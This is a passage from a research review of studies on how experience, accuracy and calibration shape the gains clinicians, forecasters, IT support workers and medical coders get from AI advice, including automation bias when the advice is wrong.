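| Both together, 140 radiologists | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |

Calibration alone appears not to predict the gain from AI, but it does once the analysis includes accuracy, because the two are correlated. The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7. A radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate has less room to improve, which lowers the gain by 0.685 points. But that radiologist is also likely to be about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated, which raises the gain by about 0.35 points. An analysis of accuracy alone gives only the net effect, about −0.34 points.

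These results don't contradict those of Yu and colleagues. Accuracy alone narrowly misses significance even with all 227 radiologists, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether radiologists knew how accurate they were. In the subsample of 140, the estimates have the same signs as in the full group but are smaller and less precise. Martin could not confirm that this subsample matches the one Yu and colleagues used. Their measure also differs from Martin's. A radiologist who lowers an estimate from 30% to 10% for a healthy patient improves on their scale but not on Martin's.

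The evidence on calibration is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Calibration no longer significantly predicts gains if the analysis leaves out the 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on their second reading of a case (p = 0.132). Their gains combine the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look, which well-calibrated people may use better. Calibration also isn't a significant predictor when it is measured differently (p = 0.238). Lower accuracy still predicts larger gains in both checks. Martin, who also worked on the online experiment, did not register the analysis in advance.

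If both relationships are real, they could help explain why years of experience didn't predict how much radiologists gained from the AI. Suppose experience makes a radiologist one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation better calibrated. By Martin's estimates, these two changes have opposite effects that nearly cancel, so the expected gain from the AI falls by only 0.19 percentage points.

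### When beginners gain more

Experiments with a wider range of clinicians often find that the gain from AI differs with experience. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues asked 302 people, from general practitioners to board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's output. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses.

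Less experienced participants gained more, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this result, because the researchers grouped people by experience, not by score. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's probabilities, while experts changed 14.7%.

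The experts also used the advice more selectively. They gained 13.4 points on images where they had been unsure and nothing where they had been confident, because their confident diagnoses were usually right already. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. When an expert's diagnosis differed from the AI's top choice, the expert switched in 53.9% of unsure cases and 29.8% of confident ones. The least experienced participants tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

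More recent work on skin cancer finds larger differences. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians used a model called PanDerm, which raised accuracy by 17% for those with low competency, 12% for those with medium competency and 6% for the highly competent. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 64.6% to 92.5%, but raised expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. With AI, generalists therefore missed fewer cancers than experts did, but their specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, fell by 6.3%. Part of their gain in sensitivity may have come from being more willing to call any lesion cancer.

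*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026), another review, also finds that less experienced readers generally gain most. For experienced readers, the benefit comes more from catching subtle injuries they would otherwise miss and, in some studies, from reading faster.

The chest X-ray experiment may have differed from these studies because its AI produced almost no average gain, which left beginners little opportunity to gain more than experienced radiologists. Another possible reason is that it tested a narrower range of experience. All its participants were radiologists, whereas the skin cancer experiments compared specialists with people who had much less training, such as general practitioners.

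Clinicians with very different levels of experience sometimes gain about equally from AI. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts. This count may overstate how often the gains are similar, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

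Task difficulty can also matter more than seniority. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they used AI. Their years of practice evidently had not taught them to detect what the AI could. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), AI raised sensitivity for cancer that had spread to the liver without changing the differences between junior and senior readers. The seniors were faster and more accurate, while the juniors detected more lesions but classified them less well.

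Some comparisons can't show whether junior or senior clinicians gain more from AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), an analysis of studies on lung nodules, found that sensitivity rose with AI assistance by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study covered seniors and the studies defined "junior" differently. In *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), junior anaesthetists scored 61.7 alone and 86.0 with a language model, close to the 91.7 of senior colleagues. But the seniors might also have improved with the model's help.

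### Resisting wrong advice

People correct some of their own mistakes when the AI is right and abandon some correct answers when it is wrong. An average gain combines these two effects, and experience could affect them differently.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 inexperienced readers had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, and the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

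The next table shows the percentage of mammograms that each group classified correctly. The last two columns use those percentages to estimate each group's accuracy with an AI that is wrong in 5% or 30% of cases, assuming that radiologists would respond to each suggestion in the same way.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall, AI wrong in 5% | Overall, AI wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
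| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, clinicians with five months of practice did nearly as well as those with 15 years. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced clinicians were right more than twice as often as the beginners. The overall advantage of experience therefore grows with the AI's error rate, from 3.8 percentage points when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases to 9.6 when it is wrong in 30%. A trial with a very accurate AI may make experience look unimportant even if experience protects against the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, cautions that the percentages don't carry over directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

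The published results compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, but not to readings made without suggestions. Very experienced radiologists would probably have classified those 12 mammograms better than beginners even without advice. Their higher score may therefore reflect greater skill at reading mammograms as well as more resistance to wrong suggestions.

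*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) has the same difficulty. It compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI.

The radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising bad advice when asked to rate its quality. They rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. A radiologist who says that AI advice is poor may therefore still follow it.

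Among the radiologists, 27.5% were misled in both of their wrong-advice cases and 28.3% resisted the advice both times. Among the other physicians, the shares were 41.7% and 17.3%. These shares imply that radiologists were right in about 50% of wrong-advice cases and the other physicians in about 38%. With correct advice, the figures were roughly 90% and 75%. The radiologists' lead was therefore similar with wrong advice (12 or 13 points) and correct advice (about 15 points), which looks like a general advantage in reading X-rays rather than a special ability to reject bad advice. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but neither years of experience nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

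Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did record unaided diagnoses in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In Sweden, 259 primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images of eardrums. They then saw the same images again with probabilities the researchers had invented, which favored the correct diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses before and after participants saw these probabilities.

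| Clinical experience | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69 → 83 | 35 → 17 |
| Up to 5 years | 64 → 81 | 40 → 24 |
| 6–10 years | 67 → 83 | 42 → 27 |
| 11 years or more | 71 → 87 | 56 → 36 |

Correct advice raised every group's accuracy by 14 to 17 points. Wrong advice lowered the most experienced physicians' accuracy by 20 points, the largest drop of any group, but they also had more correct answers to lose. Their number of correct answers fell by a net 36%, compared with 51% for the students. Whether experience protected them therefore depends on the measure. Hedman and colleagues chose one that compares errors with and without the AI in cases where it misled people who were initially right or they resisted it, and on that measure the less experienced were misled more. Only three eardrum images came with wrong advice, so a different set of images could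 easily have changed the result.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) gives clearer evidence that experience can help people resist wrong advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without commercial AI software. Three had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists.

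Kim and colleagues examined the places where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Without the marks, each of the three groups gave these places the most confident "no aneurysm" rating in 60–63% of readings. With the marks, that share fell to 23% among the beginners and 47% in the middle group, but stayed at 63% among the neuroradiologists. Because the groups did about equally well without the marks, better unaided reading of these places can't explain the difference.

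The beginners also gained the most from the software's correct marks. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other groups already caught at least 94% of aneurysms on their own. The beginners' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that change was not significant. Trusting the marks helped them find aneurysms they would have missed but led them to suspect ones that weren't there. With three readers in each group, however, the differences could reflect the individuals as much as their experience.

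The neuroradiologists' experience was specific to the task, and they were very accurate without the AI. The Swedish physicians' years of practice covered all of primary care, and even the most experienced were right about only 69% of the eardrums unaided. This may be why the neuroradiologists resisted wrong advice and the physicians often didn't. But skill doesn't always protect against wrong advice, since accuracy fell in every experience group, including the experts, when Tschandl and colleagues altered their AI's output to favor wrong diagnoses.

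An AI can also mislead skilled people by failing to flag a problem. An older kind of mammography software marks suspicious areas of the image. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes how Povyakalo and others reanalysed readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals with and without such software. With the software, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the relatively easy cancers, most of which it had marked. The six best readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones, perhaps because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Regression to the mean may account for part of that drop, since the estimates of the readers' ability came from the same experiment.

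## Forecasting tournaments with machine forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for dozens of future events, and the organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known. After enough questions, each forecaster has a track record, so researchers can measure unaided accuracy directly. Several of the clinical experiments, by contrast, measured resistance to bad advice on only two or three cases, and many relied on a panel of specialists for the right answer. The security professionals whom Logg and colleagues studied had forecast three events, far too few to measure each person's accuracy.

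A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone knows a particular subject. A person can do well on a hundred questions about currencies, elections and refugees by looking up how often similar things have happened and adjusting sensibly.

### Statistical forecasts on the SAGE platform

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied a tournament of about seven months on SAGE, a website for combining human and machine forecasts. The tournament was part of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), one aim of the programme was to find out whether seeing a model's predictions would help people forecast geopolitical events better.

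The forecasters were unpaid volunteers, randomly divided into two groups. Both groups saw a chart of past values of whatever they were forecasting, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. One group also saw a forecast from an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from a series' past values. The chart was therefore public information, while useful news about the Korean economy was private.

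The volunteers gave no estimate before seeing the model's forecast, so Abeliuk and colleagues couldn't calculate the weight of advice in the usual way. They used the group without the model as a stand-in and assumed that

forecast with the model = α × forecast without the model + (1 − α) × model's forecast.

Here 1 − α is the weight of advice. If it is 0.2, the average forecast of people who see the model should be a fifth of the way from the other group's average to the model's forecast. The standard deviation of their forecasts should also be one fifth smaller than the other group's.

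On average, people gave the model's forecast a weight of only 0.14. The variance of the forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052 when people could see the model's forecast, and that drop alone would imply a weight of 0.16.

The volunteers gave the model's forecasts less weight than people typically give a peer's advice, but this may not have been a mistake. Overall, the ARIMA forecasts were about as accurate as the volunteers' own, but they were much worse on some questions. On one question about the won, people who didn't see the model's forecast moved towards the right answer as the date approached, while people who saw it stayed closer to it. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated what would have happened if everyone had given the model more weight. Accuracy improved where the model outperformed most people, but fell by more where it didn't.

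### Recognising a helpful model

Abeliuk and colleagues also split the volunteers into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, based on 126 other questions for which nobody saw a model's forecast. They measured each model forecast's helpfulness as the share of people without the model whom it outperformed. They called a forecast confirming if it leaned the same way as the group's own view and was more extreme.

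| | More accurate half | Less accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a typical forecast that isn't confirming | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Extra weight if helpfulness is one standard deviation higher | 0.046 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Extra weight if the forecast is confirming | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Abeliuk and colleagues offer thin evidence that only the best forecasters, meaning the more accurate half of the volunteers, recognise when a model is likely to do well. The effect of the model's helpfulness on the weight forecasters gave it differed by 0.031 between the two halves. If the estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.018, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The less accurate half also gave the model so little weight that they had little room to vary it. One standard deviation of helpfulness raised the weight by about 30% in the more accurate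 half and 21% in the other, which is not a large difference.

The first row is more surprising, because people who predict well unaided have, other things equal, less reason to follow a model, yet the more accurate half gave it about twice as much weight as the other half did. By contrast, the security professionals followed advice less than laypeople did. This suggests that choosing experts by accuracy can give a different picture from choosing them by occupation.

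It's unclear whether the more accurate half were good at judging models or just good at forecasting. Someone with a sound idea of where the won will be next month can see that a forecast is implausible without knowing anything about ARIMA. Someone who understands the method might instead realise that it will fail when a central bank is about to intervene. Either person would give helpful forecasts more weight. Asking people to estimate the model's likely error before they see its forecast could separate the two, because someone who only judges plausibility needs to see the forecast first.

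Abeliuk and colleagues say they can't tell whether more engaged forecasters are better at spotting helpful models or whether spotting helpful models makes people more accurate. I think the second is less likely to explain the split, because the 126 questions came without model forecasts. Engagement could easily explain it, since a volunteer who checks the latest data every week will both forecast better and notice when the model is wrong. The weights also describe groups, so they don't show that any individual was selective.

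### What people prefer and what they use

People may give a model's forecast little weight because they are confident in their own view or because they distrust the model, and the SAGE data don't show which. Asking people which kind of advice they prefer might help, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) did so in two studies of geopolitical forecasting, reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*. People preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they liked advice from a mixture of humans and algorithms best.

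None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them. In a later study registration, *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, Himmelstein (2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, whatever the source, although the advice would have improved accuracy on average. So experienced people's stated distrust of algorithms in a survey is weak evidence that they will ignore an algorithm's advice.

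### Forecasting with a language model

An ARIMA model gives users a forecast as a line on a chart, while a language model can also explain its forecast, answer questions and criticise the user's reasoning. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this kind of help with 991 online participants in November 2023 (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Each participant forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights on December 31.

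The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. One of these was told to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and the other was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the deliberately bad one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. In an exploratory analysis that excluded it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

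The bad assistant's own forecasts were often very inaccurate. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Its users still did much better than the control group on several questions. On flights, where its direct forecast was 46% too high, they had the lowest error of the three groups. One possible reason is that many participants had no idea of the rough size of these quantities, so almost any informed conversation helped. An aviation analyst would already know roughly how many flights there are, so would gain less from being told. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate what produced the gain.

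Schoenegger and colleagues expected less skilled forecasters to gain most, but didn't consistently find this. Their test of skill was very short, with only three yes-or-no events plus guesses about how other participants would answer. One event was an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere in the world within about six weeks, which is close to certain. If such a test puts 30% of people in the wrong half, the measured difference between the halves will be only 40% as large as the real one. The study could easily have missed a moderately larger gain among less skilled people.

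*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 students and other adults in Berkeley answered forecasting questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Afterwards, Ming sorted the 42 who had used a language model by how they had worked with it. Nine who had reasoned back and forth with the model had a mean error of 3.8 (a Brier score multiplied by 100). Nine who had used it to check a guess they had already made had a mean error of 31.7, higher than the 14.7 for people without AI.

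Ming writes that the best group matched or exceeded the market, but the market's score of 3.5 was better than the group's 3.8. Participants worked in teams of three on the same ten questions, so nine people provide fewer than nine independent results. Nobody assigned the working styles, so the style Ming found most successful may be the one that good forecasters already used. The pilot measured traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility, but not participants' knowledge of the topics, so it has little bearing on domain experience.

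### How the best models compare with expert forecasters

The assistants in these experiments are far behind current systems. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), the best of 12 models was still significantly less accurate than a group of experts with strong records on the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 the gap had almost closed.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that they improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports a score of −0.26, which is not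 significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every individual bot, though some of them may have been lucky.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, provides a second comparison. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same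 season.

For ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster, human or AI, had demonstrably done better than that price by August. A system could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price, without adding any information of its own.

### What an expert adds to a stronger model

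When a model becomes as accurate as an expert, the expert's forecast may still be useful. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, distinguish whether one source should replace another from whether combining them reduces error. They ask when a language model improves a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method, but the same mathematics works for an expert who sees a model's forecast. Let d be the expert's forecast minus the model's, and e the model's forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Then

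best weight on the expert = −(average of d × e) ÷ (average of d²).

If the model gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen, its error e is 0.7. If an expert said 55%, the expert's difference from the model, d, is −0.15. The product of e and d is negative, which raises the expert's weight. An expert gains weight by disagreeing in the direction that corrects the model's errors, not merely by disagreeing often.

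Now suppose an expert has a Brier score of 0.16, on the scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The expert's errors and the model's errors both average zero, and their correlation is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the model improves and the expert stays the same. The last column gives the score of someone who keeps a weight of 0.86 on the expert, the average weight that SAGE volunteers gave their own view.

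| Model's score | Best weight on the expert | Combined score at the best weight | Combined score at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.152 |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| 0.10 | about 0 | 0.100 | 0.145 |

A weight of 0.86 is nearly ideal with the weakest model, but with the strongest it makes the combined forecast much worse than the model's own. An expert who learned from experience to discount forecasting software can therefore be wrong to do so a year later, even if the expert's own skill hasn't declined. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, then reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

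The correlation matters as much as the model's score. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best weight on the expert beside the 0.12 model would be 0.32 instead of 0.16. The combined score would be 0.108, and the improvement over the model alone would be about eight times as large as at 0.8. Private information is one way to lower the correlation, but practice at reading the same news as the model probably wouldn't lower it.

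Tiwari and colleagues show that a weaker source can improve a combined forecast, although in their data the weaker source was the AI. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four language models had 25% higher error than the existing forecasts, but combining the models with those forecasts still reduced error by 3.35%. The models helped more when a market had few traders or a crowd had few members. When a language model was shown the existing forecast before giving its own, the value it could add fell by about half. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test people, but if people react similarly, an organisation should collect the expert's forecast before showing them the model's.

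Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation for skilled forecasters and current systems. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 for general forecasting questions, using data from ForecastBench. The human forecasts in that analysis had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%, so they may not represent capable forecasters.

### Knowing the subject

Superforecasters and Metaculus Pros earn their titles by forecasting accurately on many topics, and they don't need to be experts in any of them. Abeliuk and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' forecasts, tracked over time, were not significantly better than random guessing in many domains, including politics. A diplomat may know a lot about a country's government and still be bad at turning that knowledge into probabilities.

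The diplomat might still add more to a strong model's forecast than an accurate generalist would, because what a colleague said last week isn't in the news. Current forecasting systems search the news before they answer, and that may account for much of their strength. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), Claude models from 2025 that saw only the question scored between 0.183 and 0.192, not much better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the average outcome. Generalists also work largely from published sources, so they probably have much of the same information as a system that searches.

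None of these tournaments can test this idea, because they measured forecasting skill but not knowledge of each question's subject. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest matching forecasters to questions in their field, but they didn't try it. To test the idea, researchers could recruit, for example, economists and generalists with equally good records, give both groups questions about currencies and elections, and randomly decide who sees a model's forecast. If subject knowledge helps people use a model, the economists should improve on its forecasts more than the generalists do on questions about currencies, but not on questions about elections.

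## Workplace experiments across levels of experience

Unlike the organisers of forecasting tournaments, employers have records of how long someone has done a job, but rarely of how well that person would do it without software. Two research teams have given staff an algorithm's advice on their usual work and compared its effect across levels of experience. In both studies, the longest-serving staff gained little or nothing on the main measure. The results for newcomers seem to conflict, mainly because the teams used different cutoffs between junior and senior staff.

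### A rise and then a fall

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Colleagues who couldn't log in, or whose server had stopped working, sent these workers a help ticket. The company had more than 7,000 runbooks, each a set of instructions for one recurring problem, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with the runbooks and listed the closest matches. The worker could choose one, check details such as the server address, and let the tool carry out the instructions. A worker who didn't trust any of the matches could release the ticket to be resolved by hand later.

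Each worker had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and, in most cases, the same four with minor changes using the tool. The order was random. Because everyone worked both ways on nearly identical problems, differences in general skill largely cancel out.

Overall, workers resolved 70.3% of tickets with the tool and 68.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. The table shows the tool's effect on this share, in percentage points, at each level of experience. The last column counts only the first time a worker saw each ticket, in case tickets were easier the second time.

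| Years in IT | Workers | All tickets | First appearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21.2 | −29.4 |
| 4–6 | 44 | +16.2 | −0.6 |
| 7–9 | 26 | +19.8 | +21.1 |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5.1 | +4.8 |

There is strong evidence that the tool's effect improved with experience up to nine years. Beginners did much worse with the tool and workers with seven to nine years did much better, both for all tickets and for first appearances. The decline after nine years is less certain. It is about 25 points for all tickets, which is clearly significant, but only about 16 points for first appearances, with a standard error of about 11. Neither estimate for the longest-serving workers differs significantly from zero.

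Allen and Choudhury also fitted a curve to the results:

advantage of the tool = a + b × years − c × years².

This curve peaks at b ÷ 2c years. In the version that compared each worker only with themselves, b was 0.085 and c was 0.006, so the peak was at about 7 years. Two other versions put it at about 8 and 8.4 years. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. A curve of this form has to turn somewhere, even if the real relationship only levels off, so they also fitted separate straight lines for less and more experienced workers. The line rose for the less experienced group and fell for the more experienced group.

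### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury had predicted this shape. They argue that experience improves people's ability to judge advice, but that people learn less in each additional year. Experience also makes people more averse to advice, including good advice.

Suppose better judgment improves a worker's results with the tool by 12 points in the first three years, 6 in the next three, then 3, then 1, while growing aversion to the tool lowers them by 4 points in each period. The net changes are +8, +2, −1 and −3, so the tool helps most at six years. Aversion that grows at a steady rate can therefore cause the later decline, because learning slows down.

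If aversion instead lowered results by 15 points per period, they would get worse from the start, and if it had no effect, they would keep improving. Allen and Choudhury suggest that this may explain how the security professionals behaved in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. People learn little about forecasting geopolitics from experience, so aversion would outweigh ability sooner. But because the theory can explain a rise, a fall or both, it needs separate evidence for the effects of ability and aversion.

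### Why workers rejected good advice

The tool's top suggestion was right for 90.2% of tickets, but workers chose the right runbook for only 79.6%. They rejected a right suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and corrected a wrong one on 3.6%, or about four harmful overrides for every helpful one. Because the top suggestion was usually right, workers had few opportunities to benefit from spotting bad advice. The organisers had also checked that every list included the right runbook, so releasing a ticket never improved a worker's score.

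Both beginners and veterans often rejected correct suggestions, mostly by releasing the ticket. Beginners seem to have released tickets they didn't understand, while veterans seem to have released tickets they could have resolved. The tickets that beginners released took other beginners nine minutes longer to resolve than the tickets that beginners attempted, whereas those that veterans released were no harder than the rest. Among attempted tickets, success with the tool rose steadily with experience.

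Allen and Choudhury inferred aversion from which tickets veterans released rather than measuring it directly, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. A veteran who released a ticket because it looked risky would also appear averse. It is also unclear from the data whether veterans doubted the tool's suggestion or its ability to carry out the instructions safely.

In interviews, veterans talked about being accountable for the consequences. One with 13 years of experience objected to "executing the runbook blindly", and senior staff worried about what would happen if a key server went down. Such caution can be reasonable. If a suggestion is wrong 10% of the time, running it unchecked is worthwhile only if a mistake is less than ten times as bad as having to resolve the ticket by hand. A crashed server could easily be worse than that. But in the experiment, a released ticket counted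 as unresolved, just like a failed attempt, and any damage a wrong runbook might have done didn't count. In their normal work, veterans could still have resolved the released tickets by hand.

The tool made the beginners perform worse, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The theory predicted only that they would benefit less than their colleagues. The beginners told interviewers that they couldn't evaluate some suggestions and would rather resolve a ticket properly by hand than repair a mistake later. They also didn't know how accurate the tool was. The inexperienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues seem to have made the opposite mistake and followed wrong suggestions too readily. This may be because the radiologists had to give an answer, whereas the support workers could release the ticket.

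### Coding medical charts

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency* (Wang, 2020) studied coders at a US healthcare company, who read patients' medical charts and record a code for each condition documented, such as diabetes. Reimbursement is higher for patients with more serious conditions. The team built an AI tool that highlights sentences likely to support a code. It finds about 95% of the codes, but only about 30% of its highlights are correct.

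In July 2018, 80 coders started using the tool and 468 others continued without it. Wang compared how the time per chart changed in the two groups, using 1.2 million charts. The tool saved an average of 1.62 minutes per chart, or about 11%. Coders with less than ten years in the job saved 2.14 minutes. Those with ten years or more took an estimated 0.12 minutes longer, which is not significantly different from zero. Cut-offs between 8 and 12 years gave similar results.

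These junior coders seem to have done much better than the beginners in IT support, but "under ten years" is a broad category. If we pool all the IT workers with up to nine years' experience, the beginners' large loss and their colleagues' gains average out to a gain of about 2 points. In the coding study, newer coders may likewise have gained less than those with five or eight years' experience.

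Time per chart also doesn't measure how many codes the coders found, which mattered to the company. With the tool, senior coders found an estimated 0.06 more codes per chart, although this was significant only at the 10% level. Junior coders found about as many as before. Coders in the tool group had previously found about 0.42 codes per chart, and Wang puts the average value of a code at several thousand dollars. If the estimate is right, the senior coders' extra codes were worth far more than the two minutes the junior coders saved, so the senior coders may have used the tool better by that measure.

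The tool saved coders 2.9 minutes per chart in the morning, 1.7 in the afternoon and no detectable amount at night. Morning was also when they worked fastest without it. Almost all the coders worked at all three times of day, so differences between people probably don't explain the pattern. The results suggest that people need to be alert to use the highlights well, although the difference between mornings and the rest of the day was significant only at the 10% level.

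### Does distrust explain the result?

Wang attributes the senior coders' lack of time savings to distrust. In focus groups and a survey, senior coders complained about the tool's errors more than junior coders did. One senior coder reported having to review the entire record whenever the tool highlighted any part of it. The complaints had a basis, since about seven in ten highlights were wrong.

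A small test shows how much time this habit can add. Nine coders who had never used the tool each coded the same 100 charts, following one of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Minutes per chart | Codes found per chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chart without the tool | 15.4 | 1.61 |
| See the highlights, but read everything | 21.8 | 1.64 |
| Check only the highlights | 8.5 | 1.51 |

Coders who saw the highlights but still read everything were the slowest. However, the test varied the coders' instructions rather than their trust, and people who read less will finish sooner. The result shows that distrust could slow coders down, but it doesn't show that distrust slowed the senior ones. The coders who checked only the highlights also found about 6% fewer codes than those without the tool. With three coders per group, the difference was not significant, but even a small loss would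 matter if each code is worth thousands of dollars.

### Task experience and seniority

Years in a job bring both practice at a task and seniority in the organisation. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) separate the two in *Friend or Foe?*, measuring task experience by how much of the specific task a person has done. Coders with more task experience gained more from the AI, while senior coders gained less than junior ones.

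These findings suggest that if two coders have each coded 10,000 charts, one in four years on the job and the other in twelve because of other duties, the first will gain more from the AI. If two coders are equally senior, the one who has coded more charts should gain more. Senior coders usually also have more task experience, so the difference of about 2.3 minutes between junior and senior coders in the 2020 analysis probably combines two opposing effects, and seniority alone may reduce the gain by more than 2.3 minutes.

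*Friend or Foe?* attributes senior workers' smaller gain to lower trust, which probably comes from their broader responsibilities. In a 2023 press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, titled *Contrary To Common Belief, Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work*, Agarwal says that senior employees avoid AI "because they see the risks of relying on AI's assistance". According to the release, new workers with little task experience are also at a disadvantage, which fits the beginners' results in IT support.

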